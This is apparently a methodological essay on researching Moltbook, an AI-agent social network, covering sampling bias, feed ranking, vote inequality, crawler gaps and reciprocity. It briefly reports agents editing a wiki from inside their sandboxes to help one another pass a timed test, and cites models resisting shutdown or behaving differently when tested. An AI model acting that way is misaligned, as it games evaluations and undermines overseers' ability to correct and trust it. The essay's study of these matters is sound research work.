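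Screenshots of submolt names can mislead in the same way as screenshots of posts. Alexander listed several colourful submolts, but a submolt's posts may have little to do with its name. Zerhoudi and colleagues checked 863 submolts with at least ten posts and found that AI and technology was the most common topic in 79.7% of them, including "philosophy". The submolt "travel" had no posts about travel, and the posts in "chess" were about other subjects.

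### The same problem on human social media

Human platforms also give a distorted picture of their users. Claire Robertson, Jay Van Bavel and a colleague at New York University compared social media to a funhouse mirror. Yang, Young and Vela reported for the US broadcaster PBS that a small but vocal minority of extreme users produces the distortion. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that the most active 10% of users produce over 90% of online political content.

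Suppose that 10% of users write 90% of political posts. Half of these users hold an extreme view, compared with 5% of everyone else, and everyone posts what they believe. Then 9.5% of users hold the extreme view, but 45.5% of the political posts express it. A reader who treats posts as a poll will think the view is almost five times as popular as it is. The Bath researchers warn that such impressions can also influence which policies political parties pursue.

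The false impression of Moltbook that spread in the first week came from people on another site, X, who picked out a few striking posts and ignored the rest. Moltbook's very prolific accounts did not cause it, because their output was largely spam and token commands, which few people wanted to share. Jiang and colleagues found one agent that had posted 4,535 near-identical messages, often less than ten seconds apart.

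On a human platform, counting each user once instead of each post once removes much of the distortion, and a survey can reach people who rarely post. Counting each agent once would not make a set of viral screenshots more typical, so researchers need to compare the screenshots with a crawl of the whole site.

### What a single screenshot can prove

A genuine screenshot is still good evidence that something is possible. One authentic anti-human manifesto would refute the claim that safety training prevents language models from writing them, even if an owner had ordered it, provided that the model wrote the text and the owner didn't just paste it in. The messaging posts also pointed to something real, since Eudaemon_0's owner had built an app that let agents communicate privately.

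A post proves only that an agent wrote it, and the events it describes may never have happened. Alexander saw one agent thank another for a useful tip and add that it "used to spend weeks" debating how to design software. He first took this as evidence that agents were learning from one another. Then he realised that no agent could have spent weeks on such a debate, and that this kind of agent had existed for only a few weeks anyway.

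He therefore suggested asking whether a post has real causes and real effects. If an agent complains about a tedious cryptocurrency project, is it actually working on one, and does it avoid similar projects later? If a religion forbids the use of tools on the Sabbath, do its followers stop using them in their ordinary work? One agent called for a strike on 1 March, and two others offered to join. A screenshot can show these posts, but only records of the agents' work could show whether any of them went on strike.

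Stewart, whose checks did most to discredit the screenshots, still told Field that scheming by AI systems "is a real thing that we should care about", and cited research in which models had resisted shutdown or behaved differently when they recognised a test. But he considered Moltbook "not a very clean experiment" for observing such behaviour, because owners can steer what their agents post.

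## How do votes and feed ranking distort what is seen and what is written?

Hardly anyone reads Moltbook evenly, because human visitors and agents start from a feed. Most feeds use engagement ranking, which orders posts by votes, comments and recency. New sorts posts by time alone, Top by votes and Discussed by comments, while Hot favours posts that are both recent and popular. Reddit's published code, which may differ from Moltbook's, shows how a ranking like Hot can work. It adds the logarithm of a post's net upvotes to a number that grows with posting time, so a post with ten times the net upvotes ranks level with one posted 12.5 hours later.

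Collecting posts from the top of a ranked feed down produces an unusual sample. Ranking can also affect what agents write, because they usually read a feed before posting.

### How unequal attention is

Researchers usually measure this inequality with the Gini coefficient. It is the average absolute difference between the upvote totals of two accounts picked at random (possibly the same one twice), divided by twice the mean total. It is 0 if every account has the same number of upvotes and close to 1 if one account has nearly all of them. If one of ten accounts has every upvote, it is 0.9.

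In Moltbook's first 12 days, the Gini coefficient across accounts was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received, according to *Let There Be Claws*. The top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of the upvotes. Much of this inequality comes from the 16 most upvoted accounts, without which the upvote coefficient falls to 0.837.

The most upvoted post in that dataset had 886,840 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 65 times as many posts over a period that includes the same 12 days, but their most upvoted post had 7,858. Moltbook may have removed votes or posts before the second crawl reached them. In the larger dataset, the top 1% of agents hold 43.5% of upvotes and the Gini coefficient is about 0.9, which probably describes the site better than 0.992.

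Estimates for individual posts also differ. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A Gini coefficient is always at least as large as the top group's share of the votes minus its share of the posts, so the coefficient for these posts must be at least 0.87. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 0.78 for posts, so the top 10% of posts in their data received at most 88% of upvotes. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives 0.68 for a set of 28,683 posts. A few posts with very high vote counts can produce differences of this size.

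Most of what agents write gets no reaction. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 53.9% of posts have no upvotes, 59.6% have no comments and 45.8% have neither. Of the 6.7 million comments, 97.3% have no upvotes. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that 72% of posts had no comments over a longer period. But token-minting commands make up more than half of that dataset, and an agent has little reason to reply to one. These figures therefore overstate how often agents ignore posts that are meant as conversation.

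### What a reader sees from the top

Highly ranked posts come disproportionately from established accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a post got any reaction was its author's karma, the score an agent accumulates from votes. Agents with more than 1,000 karma got a reaction to 95.8% of their posts. Early arrival also helps. In *Let There Be Claws*, the median agent had 21 upvotes among the first quarter of agents to post and one among the last quarter, although the early agents also had more time to collect votes.

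About 85% of posts with at least 500 words got a reaction, compared with 17% of posts with ten words or fewer. If a researcher keeps only posts that got a reaction, the ratio of the longest posts to the shortest will be about five times what it is on the site. Someone who reads only those posts may conclude that agents write more elaborately than they usually do.

The choice of feed matters because upvotes and comments often go to different posts. Their correlation across posts is 0.32 in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, although *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) reports 0.64 for discussions of science. One post had two upvotes and, by Moltbook's count, 99,463 comments.

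Spam is a large part of the reason. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with repetitive comments. These are 0.8% of all posts but carry about half of all the comments collected. Researchers who crawl from Discussed will probably collect many of these threads and may conclude that agents are obsessively repetitive. Crawling from New avoids this selection, but the crawler has to run around the clock because what agents post changes from hour to hour.

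### Why upvotes are a poor measure of approval

De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes on Moltbook grow more slowly than discussions, with an exponent of 0.79 against about 1 on Reddit. This makes it harder to read votes as approval. A researcher who measured approval by upvotes per comment would conclude that Moltbook's agents like a post less the more they discuss it.

The obvious explanation is that large discussions are arguments, but De Marzo and colleagues found no support for it. Threads in which more comments expressed agreement than disagreement had an exponent of 0.75, slightly further from Reddit's than the 0.81 for the other threads. They also tested three other explanations:

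- **Downvotes:** agents might use them more in large discussions. But only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes were downvotes, and including them leaves the exponent at 0.79.
- **The author's standing:** agents might vote for well-known authors whatever the discussion. But the exponent stays below 1 among authors with low, medium and high karma (0.91, 0.84 and 0.67).
- **Timing:** votes might stop arriving before comments do. But when De Marzo and colleagues compared posts of the same age, the exponent was about 0.67 at every age from two hours to three days.

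The cause remains unknown. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents' heartbeat checklist included commenting as a routine step long before it added voting, around 1 March. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the exponent stayed below 1 for months afterwards. Repeated commenting is another possible cause. An agent can comment on a post many times but presumably upvote it only once, so comments could grow faster than votes even if every agent in the thread approved of the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found about 59,000 threads in which an agent other than the post's author left at least five comments. Counting distinct commenters instead of comments would test this explanation.

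The scarcity of downvotes causes a more basic problem. A post with a score of zero may be one that agents disliked, thought unremarkable or never saw. A high score does not show that agents endorse what a post says, either. Using automatic labels, Zerhoudi and colleagues identified the ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content, who together had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. These totals do not establish that agents approve of such content, because agents hardly downvote anything and the API gives only vote totals, so researchers cannot tell who voted or what else those voters had seen.

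### What agents write after reading the feed

Several researchers suspect that ranking creates a feedback loop: early votes move a post up the feed, where it collects more votes. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* attributes the extreme inequality in comments partly to the hot page, and Zerhoudi and colleagues explain the correlation between comments and upvotes in a similar way. Neither paper tests this by experiment, and the same inequality could arise because some posts are more interesting to agents.

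Reactions come so quickly that, for most posts, such a loop would have to act within the first day. Half of all first comments arrive within 55 seconds, which suggests that many commenters are watching for new posts. De Marzo and colleagues found that after one day the average post already has 99.4% of the upvotes it will have after three. A few posts attract comments for days, and a reader is especially likely to find these posts near the top of a feed.

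Ranking can also influence what agents write. In a demonstration log from ChatBotKit, which sells software for building agents, an agent read the feed, decided that its dominant genre was well-written confessions of unreliability, and drafted a post commenting on that genre. The agent's persona seems designed to seek upvotes, and the agent could not publish the draft because its owner had not finished setting up the account. The log is therefore weak evidence of how common this is, but it shows how a popular subject can lead to more posts about it.

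Posts written this way are not independent observations. If 100 agents read the same page and write about its leading topic, a researcher has 100 posts but much less than 100 posts' worth of information about what agents choose to discuss. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of posts in each group that shares an influence, and r is the correlation between posts in the same group. If 10,000 posts fall into groups of 100 and r is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. The posts are then only as informative as about 1,700 independent ones, and the usual margin of error should be 2.4 times as wide. Researchers cannot easily estimate r for Moltbook, because a crawl does not record which posts an agent read before it wrote.

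The history of another site, a small public wiki, does record both what each agent wrote and what it could see beforehand. In June 2026, thousands of agents discovered that they could edit the wiki from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they were working, and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, modelled the agents as copying what was on display. Copying alone was enough to reproduce how many agents gathered on each page, how often they used particular pieces of text in their names, and how each page was consistent in itself but different from the others. Other mechanisms might produce the same patterns, but the result makes it risky to assume that each agent would have shown a shared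 site's common habits if it had been alone.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports similar evidence from a controlled experiment in which groups searched for the location with the highest payoff and could see their neighbours' guesses. Language-model agents copied more than human participants did, and their copying was undiscriminating. The correlation between how often an agent copied and how well it performed was 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for agents that used statistical search methods. If agents on Moltbook behave similarly, a post's position in the feed may influence them more than its quality does.

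### Do agents adapt to the votes they receive?

Agents could also respond to votes on their own posts by writing more of whatever proved popular. Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks seem to conflict on whether they do.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, divided each agent's posts into consecutive windows of, for example, ten, and picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest in each window. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to measure how far apart two sets of posts were. If an agent learns from votes, its next window should be closer to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. They called the sum of these two movements net progress. As a baseline, they shuffled the scores among the posts in each window and recalculated it. Net progress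 centred on zero, and its distribution almost coincided with the shuffled one.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MoltNet* that agents "respond strongly to social rewards". They measured how similar each agent's posts were to its persona, the description in its profile, before and after its most upvoted post. For 71% of 9,214 agents, the later posts resembled the persona less. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

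| | Li and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Those with enough posts to fill two windows | 9,214 with a persona of at least 50 characters and at least three posts |
| Votes | High and low scores within each window | The agent's single most upvoted post |
| What they measured | Movement towards high-scoring posts and away from low-scoring ones | Change in similarity to the persona |
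| Baseline | The same posts with shuffled scores | None |
| Result | No sign of adaptation | Posts drift away from the persona |

These results are compatible, because an agent can move away from its persona without moving towards the kind of post that earned it votes. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether later posts resembled the popular one, and without a control group they cannot show that the votes caused the drift. *MoltNet* also reports that agents' writing becomes less like their personas during their first seven days, regardless of votes. Token-minting commands make up 57.2% of the posts in the dataset, with a huge burst on 9 February. An agent that started minting that day would have drifted from its persona regardless of how its earlier posts had scored.

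Feng and colleagues also report that agents post more after a success. Among agents with the highest karma, about 60% of posts came after the agent's most upvoted one, compared with about 35% among agents with low karma. But if the most upvoted of n posts is equally likely to be any of them, the expected share of posts after it is (n − 1)/2n, or 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten. The 35% is therefore about what chance would produce for agents that post little. The 60% is above chance, but this may only be because early posts got votes more easily. Competition for attention increased sharply in early February, when the share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32%.

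Li and colleagues' baseline makes their null result more convincing, but their test could still miss a real effect. It covers only agents that post often, many of which may be running scripts. More than half of all posts have no upvotes, so many windows probably contain ties, which make the choice of low-scoring posts arbitrary. The agents may also have rarely seen their scores, because both studies use data from before March, when Moltbook's heartbeat checklist first prioritized activity on an agent's own posts.

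In a second test, Li and colleagues found that commenting on a post did not make an agent's own later posts more like it. Agents may still briefly copy what they have just read, which would fit the other evidence of copying. The test could miss this because it averaged over windows of, for example, 20 posts. If an agent's next post were 0.2 more similar to the one it had commented on, and the other 19 were unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.01.

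Existing data could settle part of the dispute. For each of Feng and colleagues' agents, a researcher could pick a random post, treat it as the most upvoted one, and measure the drift again. If the drift is just as large, the votes did not cause it. If the drift is larger after the post that was actually most upvoted, Li and colleagues' measure could show whether the agents moved towards what had been popular. Even then, a popular post might differ from an agent's other posts in ways that also predict what the agent writes next, and only randomly assigned votes would rule that out.

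### Experiments on human platforms

Experiments on people have separated the effects of ranking and votes from the appeal of the content. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), known as the Music Lab study, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no download counts. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Downloads were more unequal when people could see these counts, and more unequal still when the site sorted the songs by popularity. Song rankings also differed between worlds. "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

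Moltbook has run only once, so it resembles a single Music Lab world. If agents copy what they see, different early posts might have made different topics popular. Researchers cannot learn how much the topics would have differed by collecting more posts from the same site.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave an upvote to 4,049 of 101,281 new comments on a social news site and a downvote to another 1,942. The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. The downvotes had no lasting effect on scores, because other users corrected them.

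*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) audited the feed ranking on Twitter (now X). For 806 users, it compared posts from the ranked timeline with the newest posts from accounts each user followed. Among political posts, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest, and 46% expressed hostility to political opponents, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose.

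An audit like this would be the easiest of the three to repeat on Moltbook. A researcher could save the first page of the Hot, Top, Discussed and New feeds at the same moments for several weeks and compare their contents. This would measure how ranking changes what readers see, but not whether it changes what agents write.

The Music Lab design could show that, but it needs several copies of the site that start out the same and then develop separately. Researchers could run such copies with their own agents, though those agents would lack the variety of models and personas that different owners give their agents on Moltbook. Meta could instead divide the existing agents into groups that see only their own group's posts.

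Randomised votes would be more practical on the live site. Meta could add them, or researchers could have their own agents upvote a random selection of new posts. They could then see whether other agents voted differently and whether the author's next posts became more like the upvoted one, which is the question on which Li and colleagues and Feng and colleagues disagree. If half of posts would get an upvote from another agent anyway, about 10,000 posts in each group would be enough to detect a change of two percentage points in that share. At October's rate of posting, the site produces that many posts in two days. Spreading the experiment over several weeks would be better, because posts compete for space in the feed and upvoting half of them at once would change how many agents see the rest.

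## Which posts and comments do the datasets miss?

Almost every study of Moltbook relies on a crawl, and crawls of the same days have produced datasets of very different sizes. For the site's first twelve days, one dataset has about 369,000 posts and another has about 20,000. Some of this difference comes from how the crawlers worked, and the rest is unexplained.

### How a crawler loses posts

A crawler collects posts by repeatedly requesting lists of them from the site's API. The site limits both the number of posts in each response and the number of requests a program may make in a given time.

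Some crawlers poll the site live, requesting the newest posts at fixed intervals. Gautam and colleagues' Observatory requests 50 posts every two minutes by default, which allows at most 36,000 a day. This was usually enough in March and April, when the median day had 20,421 posts. But if agents publish 500 posts in two minutes, the crawler gets the latest 50 and misses the other 450, which have already moved down the list.

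Other crawlers go through the site's history by requesting one page of a feed after another until none remain. Brach and colleagues did this with the Top, New and Discussed feeds. In a feed sorted by votes or comments, posts can change places during the crawl, so the crawler may collect some twice and miss others. A late crawl also misses posts that have already been deleted.

Comments take more work to collect than posts, because the crawler has to make at least one extra request for each post. The Observatory began collecting them on 2 February, five days after it began collecting posts. Gautam and colleagues audited their archive and found that, of the 728,759 posts that had comments according to Moltbook's own counter, only 173,157 (23.8%) had any comment in the archive. This affects studies of replies that use the archive, such as Manik and Wang's. If the missing comments are a random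 selection, estimates of the share of replies that are toxic will still be about right, but estimates of the number of replies per post will be far too low.

The audit also estimates that the Observatory captured fewer than 10% of the posts from 9 February, when posting surged to 371,085. This estimate appears to come from dividing the crawler's daily maximum of 36,000 by 371,085, which gives 9.7%. However, Gautam and colleagues present 371,085 as a count from the archive, which would mean the crawler collected about ten times its supposed maximum that day.

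The archive's size suggests that the crawler sometimes exceeded the maximum. If the days in March and April averaged about 20,400 posts, the first 33 days must account for about 1.7 million of the archive's 2.6 million posts, or 51,000 a day. The crawler may have run faster than its default settings or gone back for older posts. A count of 371,085 is also plausible for the whole site. De Marzo and colleagues had 369,209 posts up to 8 February, and Brach and colleagues list a version of the same dataset with about 760,000 up to 9 February, a difference of about 390,000. The archive may therefore contain most of that day's posts, and anyone can check by counting its entries for the date.

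### The limit of 100 comments

Moltbook's API returns at most 100 comments when a crawler requests a post's discussion, down from 1,000 in the site's first days. De Marzo and colleagues stored only the first 100 comments on each post for the first version of their paper, in February 2026. Using the total comment counts that the API reports separately for each post, they found that they had stored about 24% of all comments. Only 2.9% of posts had more than 100 comments, but these posts had about 83% of the comments.

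By the October version, the crawler was making repeated requests for long discussions, and it had stored 113,707 comments from the largest one. De Marzo and colleagues still cannot be sure that the long discussions are complete, so they leave out every post with 100 or more comments when they analyse thread structure and how quickly activity fades. This removes only 0.49% of posts (20,564), but those posts have about 62% of all comments. Their findings on how deep and wide discussions grow apply only to posts with fewer than 100 comments.

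The excluded threads contain less conversation than the 62% suggests, because spam bots wrote many of the comments. The 33,578 bot-flooded posts have roughly 10 million stored comments. At most 3.3 million of these are in threads with fewer than 100 comments, so at least 6.7 million are in the excluded threads, where they probably make up more than half of all comments. The limit also doesn't affect findings that need only the number of comments, such as the finding that upvotes grow slowly with discussion size.

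Other researchers describe the API differently. *Let There Be Claws* reports that it returned direct comments on a post but no replies to them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no way to page through deep threads, so they crawled 7,243 busy posts a second time to get the full discussions. They still have only 25,786 of the 99,463 comments that Moltbook reports for one post. The API may have changed between crawls, or the researchers may have used different parts of it. Either way, discussions on any site will look shallow if the crawler cannot collect replies to comments.

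### The main datasets compared

Several more datasets are useful for comparison. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) uses a single scrape from 31 January. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes a dataset compiled by Xirui Li, which Li, Li and Zhou also used to test whether agents adapt to votes. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected a snapshot of the first three weeks for *Do Agents Repair When Challenged — or Just Reply?* *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) uses one crawl of the first seven weeks, and *MoltGraph* (2026) offers a much smaller dataset for detecting agents that coordinate.

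| Dataset | Period (2026) | Posts | Comments | Method | Gaps reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | One scrape | Comments beyond 1,000 per post |
| *Let There Be Claws* | 28 January–8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | List of posts, then comments for each | Comments beyond 100 per post; all replies to comments |
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January–7 February | about 232,000 | 2.2 million | Paging through three feeds | – |
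| Xirui Li, in *Autoreflection* | 27 January–8 February | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | Point-in-time crawl | Some activity by at least one agent |
| De Marzo and colleagues, February version | 27 January–8 February | 369,209 | 3,026,275 | Polling | About 76% of comments |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–17 February | about 7.9 million | 10.7 million | Snapshot | – |
| *MoltGraph* | 30 days | 57,465 | 101,500 | Continuous crawl | – |
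| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | Repeated crawl, with a second pass over busy posts | Some nested comments |
| *Do AI Agents Gossip?* | 27 January–16 March | 2,126,738 | – | One crawl | – |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January–14 April | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 | Polling | Over 90% of posts on 9 February; all comments on 76% of commented posts |
| *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* | 28 January–31 July | 3,251,763 | 17,746,686 | API scripts | – |
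| De Marzo and colleagues, October version | 27 January–6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | Polling | About 15% of new posts from June; some comments on the oldest posts |

A dataset described as complete may still miss part of the site. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) uses "the complete public dataset", meaning everything that two other groups had released. It combines 2.36 million posts from one group with 3.16 million comments from the other, Feng and colleagues. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected more than twice as many comments over a similar period.

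### Why the datasets disagree

De Marzo and colleagues write that their crawler captured essentially all posts in the launch weeks. Measured against their 369,209 posts, Xirui Li's dataset has 79% of the posts from the first twelve days, Brach and colleagues' dataset has 63% (it covers one day fewer), and the *Let There Be Claws* dataset has 5%.

*Behind the Prompt* seems to contradict this. Its dataset covers the same days and is about as large, but reportedly contains only 51.7% of the site's posts, which implies a total of 717,541. De Marzo and colleagues' dataset reached about that many posts one day later, after the surge of 9 February. If the total dates from that day, the 51.7% comes from dividing twelve days of posts by thirteen days' worth, and both datasets may be nearly complete for the first twelve days.

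The small size of the dataset in *Let There Be Claws* is harder to explain. The paper states that the crawl collected all posts in the period, but also warns that pagination may have missed some at busy times. Busy times cannot be the whole reason, because the dataset has four posts from 28 January, a very quiet day for which Holtz has 44.

A crawl that catches 5% of posts can make a rare theme look up to 18 times as common as it is, and it also makes agents look less persistent. In *Let There Be Claws*, 67.6% of the agents that posted did so only once, compared with 28.5% in the Observatory's archive. Part of the gap exists because the archive covers more days, and part because of the missing data. If a crawl catches 5.4% of posts at random, 92% of the agents that posted four times and appear in the data will seem to have posted only once.

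Zhang and colleagues' dataset seems too large. It has 7.9 million posts from three weeks, while De Marzo and colleagues collected only 4.2 million in eight months. Zhang and colleagues' dataset averages 376,000 posts a day, about as many as the Observatory recorded on its busiest day.

The extra posts do not seem to come from the ordinary communities. Zhang and colleagues count 4,171 posts in the submolt "ponderings" and 7,100 in "crypto", while Brach and colleagues count 2,612 and 3,082 over a period about half as long. The longer period could explain these differences, but Zhang and colleagues' total is 34 times as large. The rest must be posts in other submolts, such as those for minting crypto tokens, or repeated records of the same posts. A crawler that polls the same list can save a post several times, but whether this happened is unknown. Zhang and colleagues' findings do not depend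 on the total, because they analyse discussions in five communities with between 2,636 and 5,485 posts each.

The surge of 9 February accounts for some of the disagreement between the longer datasets. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* has 814,500 more posts than Zerhoudi and colleagues' dataset but covers only one more week, which at March's pace would add about 143,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that posting peaked at 148,897 a day on 11 and 12 February, so their dataset must be missing at least 220,000 of the posts that the Observatory counted on 9 February. Because token-minting commands dominated that surge, a crawl that missed it makes the site look more conversational.

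Researchers also filter out posts after a crawl, but this can leave in more spam than they intend. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* drops five minting communities and every submolt with fewer than one comment per 20 posts. This removes 21% of its posts, and it calls the rest a conversational corpus. But in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, minting commands were 62.8% of all posts, many of them presumably in "general". If the share was similar in the *Gossip* dataset before filtering, minting commands still make up more than half of the conversational corpus.

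### How missing comments affect reciprocity

Missing comments could undermine one of the best-known findings about Moltbook, that agents rarely answer one another. Researchers usually count a tie from agent A to agent B if A has commented on something B wrote. Reciprocity is the share of ties that are returned.

| Study | Period | What counts as a tie | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Let There Be Claws* | First 12 days | A direct comment on a post | 1.0% |
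| Gautam and colleagues | First 78 days | A comment on a post | 5.85% reported, 2.8% from their counts |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | First 40 days | A directed interaction between two agents | 3.3% |
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | A reply to a post or comment | 19.7% |

Part of the confusion comes from how the share of returned ties is calculated. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 18,855 pairs of agents with ties in both directions, among 1,151,825 ties. Each pair contains two returned ties, so 3.3% of ties are returned. Dividing the number of pairs by the number of ties gives 1.6% instead. Gautam and colleagues report 1,774 such pairs among 127,238 ties, which gives 2.8% by the first method and 1.4% by the second. Neither matches the 5.85% in their paper.

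Incomplete data lowers reciprocity in a predictable way. Let r be the true reciprocity, and suppose the crawl catches each tie independently with probability q. It then recognises a returned tie only if it has caught the ties in both directions, so

observed reciprocity = q × r

If the true figure is 10% and the crawl catches a quarter of the ties, a researcher will find 2.5%. Real losses are largest in the busiest threads rather than random, and *Let There Be Claws* warns that these threads may contain a disproportionate share of the returned ties. But the formula shows that incomplete data could easily produce a gap like the one between 1.0% and 3.3%, since one crawl would only need to catch 30% as many ties as the other. Zerhoudi and colleagues also observed agents for four more weeks, so the agents had more time to answer one another.

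The definition of reciprocity matters at least as much. Holtz's data overlap with the first days of *Let There Be Claws*, where reciprocity on a typical day was below 1%. But Holtz counts replies to comments, so when an author answers a commenter under their own post, that counts as a returned tie, which *Let There Be Claws* misses. Holtz's dataset contains about 8,000 replies to comments and 6,899 pairs with ties in both directions, so the replies could account for most of the returned ties. Holtz's scrape also collected up to 1,000 comments per post.

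Even so, reciprocity was probably low after the first days. If Zerhoudi and colleagues caught only half of the ties, the true figure would be about 6.5%. For it to reach the 22% that they cite for Twitter, their crawl must have caught only 15% of the ties. The Twitter figure is also a doubtful standard because it measures how often people follow their followers back, not how often they reply. A fair comparison needs the same definition on both sites, which is one reason to compare Moltbook directly with Reddit.

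*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also finds unusually little reciprocity. It cautions that the pattern may come from owners' prompts or the platform's design rather than from the agents.

### Comparisons with Reddit

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* compares Moltbook's first six months with Reddit from 23 January to 26 July 2008. Reddit had just begun to let users create their own communities, so both sites were at a similar stage. But Reddit was growing steadily, while Moltbook peaked in its second week and then declined.

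To compare the range of topics, the study uses at most 200 post titles from each community, and for several measures it leaves out communities with fewer than 50 posts. The 200-title limit keeps the largest communities from dominating, so the results describe communities rather than posts. "General" has about 60% of the posts in the Observatory's archive but can contribute no more titles than a submolt with 200 posts. The comparison finds that Moltbook's communities are more uniform internally and more similar to one another. Several have almost identical titles throughout, which may be spam, and this repetition lowers the measured variety.

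The study also examines how groups of three users comment on one another. On Moltbook, the pattern that stands out is one agent commenting on two others who do not respond. Missing comments would create this pattern by hiding the responses. But the dataset's 17.7 million comments are close to the 19.6 million that De Marzo and colleagues had collected two months later, so comments missed only by this crawl are probably not the main reason why this pattern stands out. Both crawls could still have missed the same comments, because they used the same API.

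Zhang and colleagues compare how often commenters return to a discussion after someone challenges their comment, for example by asking for a source. Commenters returned after 40.9% of challenges on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. The study used five submolts that each had a counterpart on Reddit and at least 750 replies to comments, with less than half of those replies coming from the submolt's five busiest authors. Requiring many replies favours Moltbook's more conversational communities, so it probably makes the measured gap smaller.

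The Reddit data is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues meant to use comments from 2018 to 2021, but they loaded at most 3 million per subreddit, roughly in chronological order. As a result, the data for two of the five subreddits covers only 2018, and the data for two others stops in 2019. Only r/philosophy covers all four years. The communities also match imperfectly, since Moltbook's "ai" is paired with r/science. To check whether Reddit's maturity explained the results, the researchers repeated the analysis with each subreddit's first six months. Every difference between the platforms was still at least tenfold.

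Missing data is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Replies to other comments make up 6.4% of comments in the five submolts and 66.3% in the subreddits. The true shares could be equal only if the Moltbook crawl was 29 times as likely to capture a direct comment on a post as a reply to a comment. *Let There Be Claws* shows that a crawl can miss all such replies, but Zerhoudi and colleagues made a second pass to collect them and still found that 85.6% of threads had no replies to comments.

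How often agents respond to challenges is less certain. The researchers identified challenges by searching for phrases such as "that's wrong". When a language model checked a sample of the matching comments, it classified 66% of those from Reddit as challenges, but only 22% of those from Moltbook. The simplest correction for this reduces the ratio between the two sites' response rates from about 33 to about 11.

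### Lessons from Twitter and Reddit

Researchers had similar problems with human platforms. *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared the free sample of tweets from Twitter's Streaming API with the full stream, which Twitter sold. The free sample contained a little over 40% of the tweets about Syria. It sometimes reproduced the ranking of popular hashtags less accurately than random samples of the same size.

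Gaffney and Matias (2018), in *Caveat Emptor, Computational Social Science*, examined a corpus advertised as containing every public Reddit comment. Reddit numbers its posts and comments in sequence, so they could find missing items from gaps in the numbers. They judged the risk from missing data highest for studies of networks and of individual users' histories, and lower for studies that only compare how much people participate. The same ranking makes sense for Moltbook, because one missing comment can make a mutual tie look one-way but hardly changes the share of comments about a given topic. The ranking also applies to the human side of Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which uses a later Reddit archive by the same compiler.

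Moltbook identifies posts by long random strings, so researchers cannot find missing posts by looking for gaps in a number sequence. The site's comment counters show how many comments a crawl should have found on each post it collected, but they cannot reveal posts it missed. Only 33 of the Observatory's 1.2 million comments belong to no stored post, but this does not show that few posts are missing, because a crawler that looks for comments post by post will rarely find any under a post it has missed.

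Comparing the datasets with one another would be more informative. Several are public and keep Moltbook's identifiers, so a researcher could list the posts that appear in one but not in another. The list would show whether the missing posts come mainly from busy hours, particular agents or token minting, and whether the 7.9 million posts include duplicates. It would not include posts that every crawler missed.

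## Which agents join, which stay, and which vanish from the record?

Every agent on Moltbook is there because a person installed OpenClaw and then told the agent to join. Most people who use language models have done neither. Some OpenClaw users had good reason to keep their agents off the site, since an agent that handles confidential work could leak it in public. Nobody knows how many OpenClaw agents never joined or how they differ from those that did. Researchers therefore cannot weight Moltbook's agents to represent AI agents in general.

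Little is known about the owners. Each needs an X account to confirm ownership, and much of the early publicity was on X, so heavy X users are probably over-represented. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.5% of a random sample of 20,000 posts were in English. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that activity peaks during North American and European business hours, which suggests that many owners live there. The pattern is much weaker in Gautam and colleagues' archive, where each hour of the day has between 3.45% and 5.34% of posts, perhaps because token-minting scripts run around the clock.

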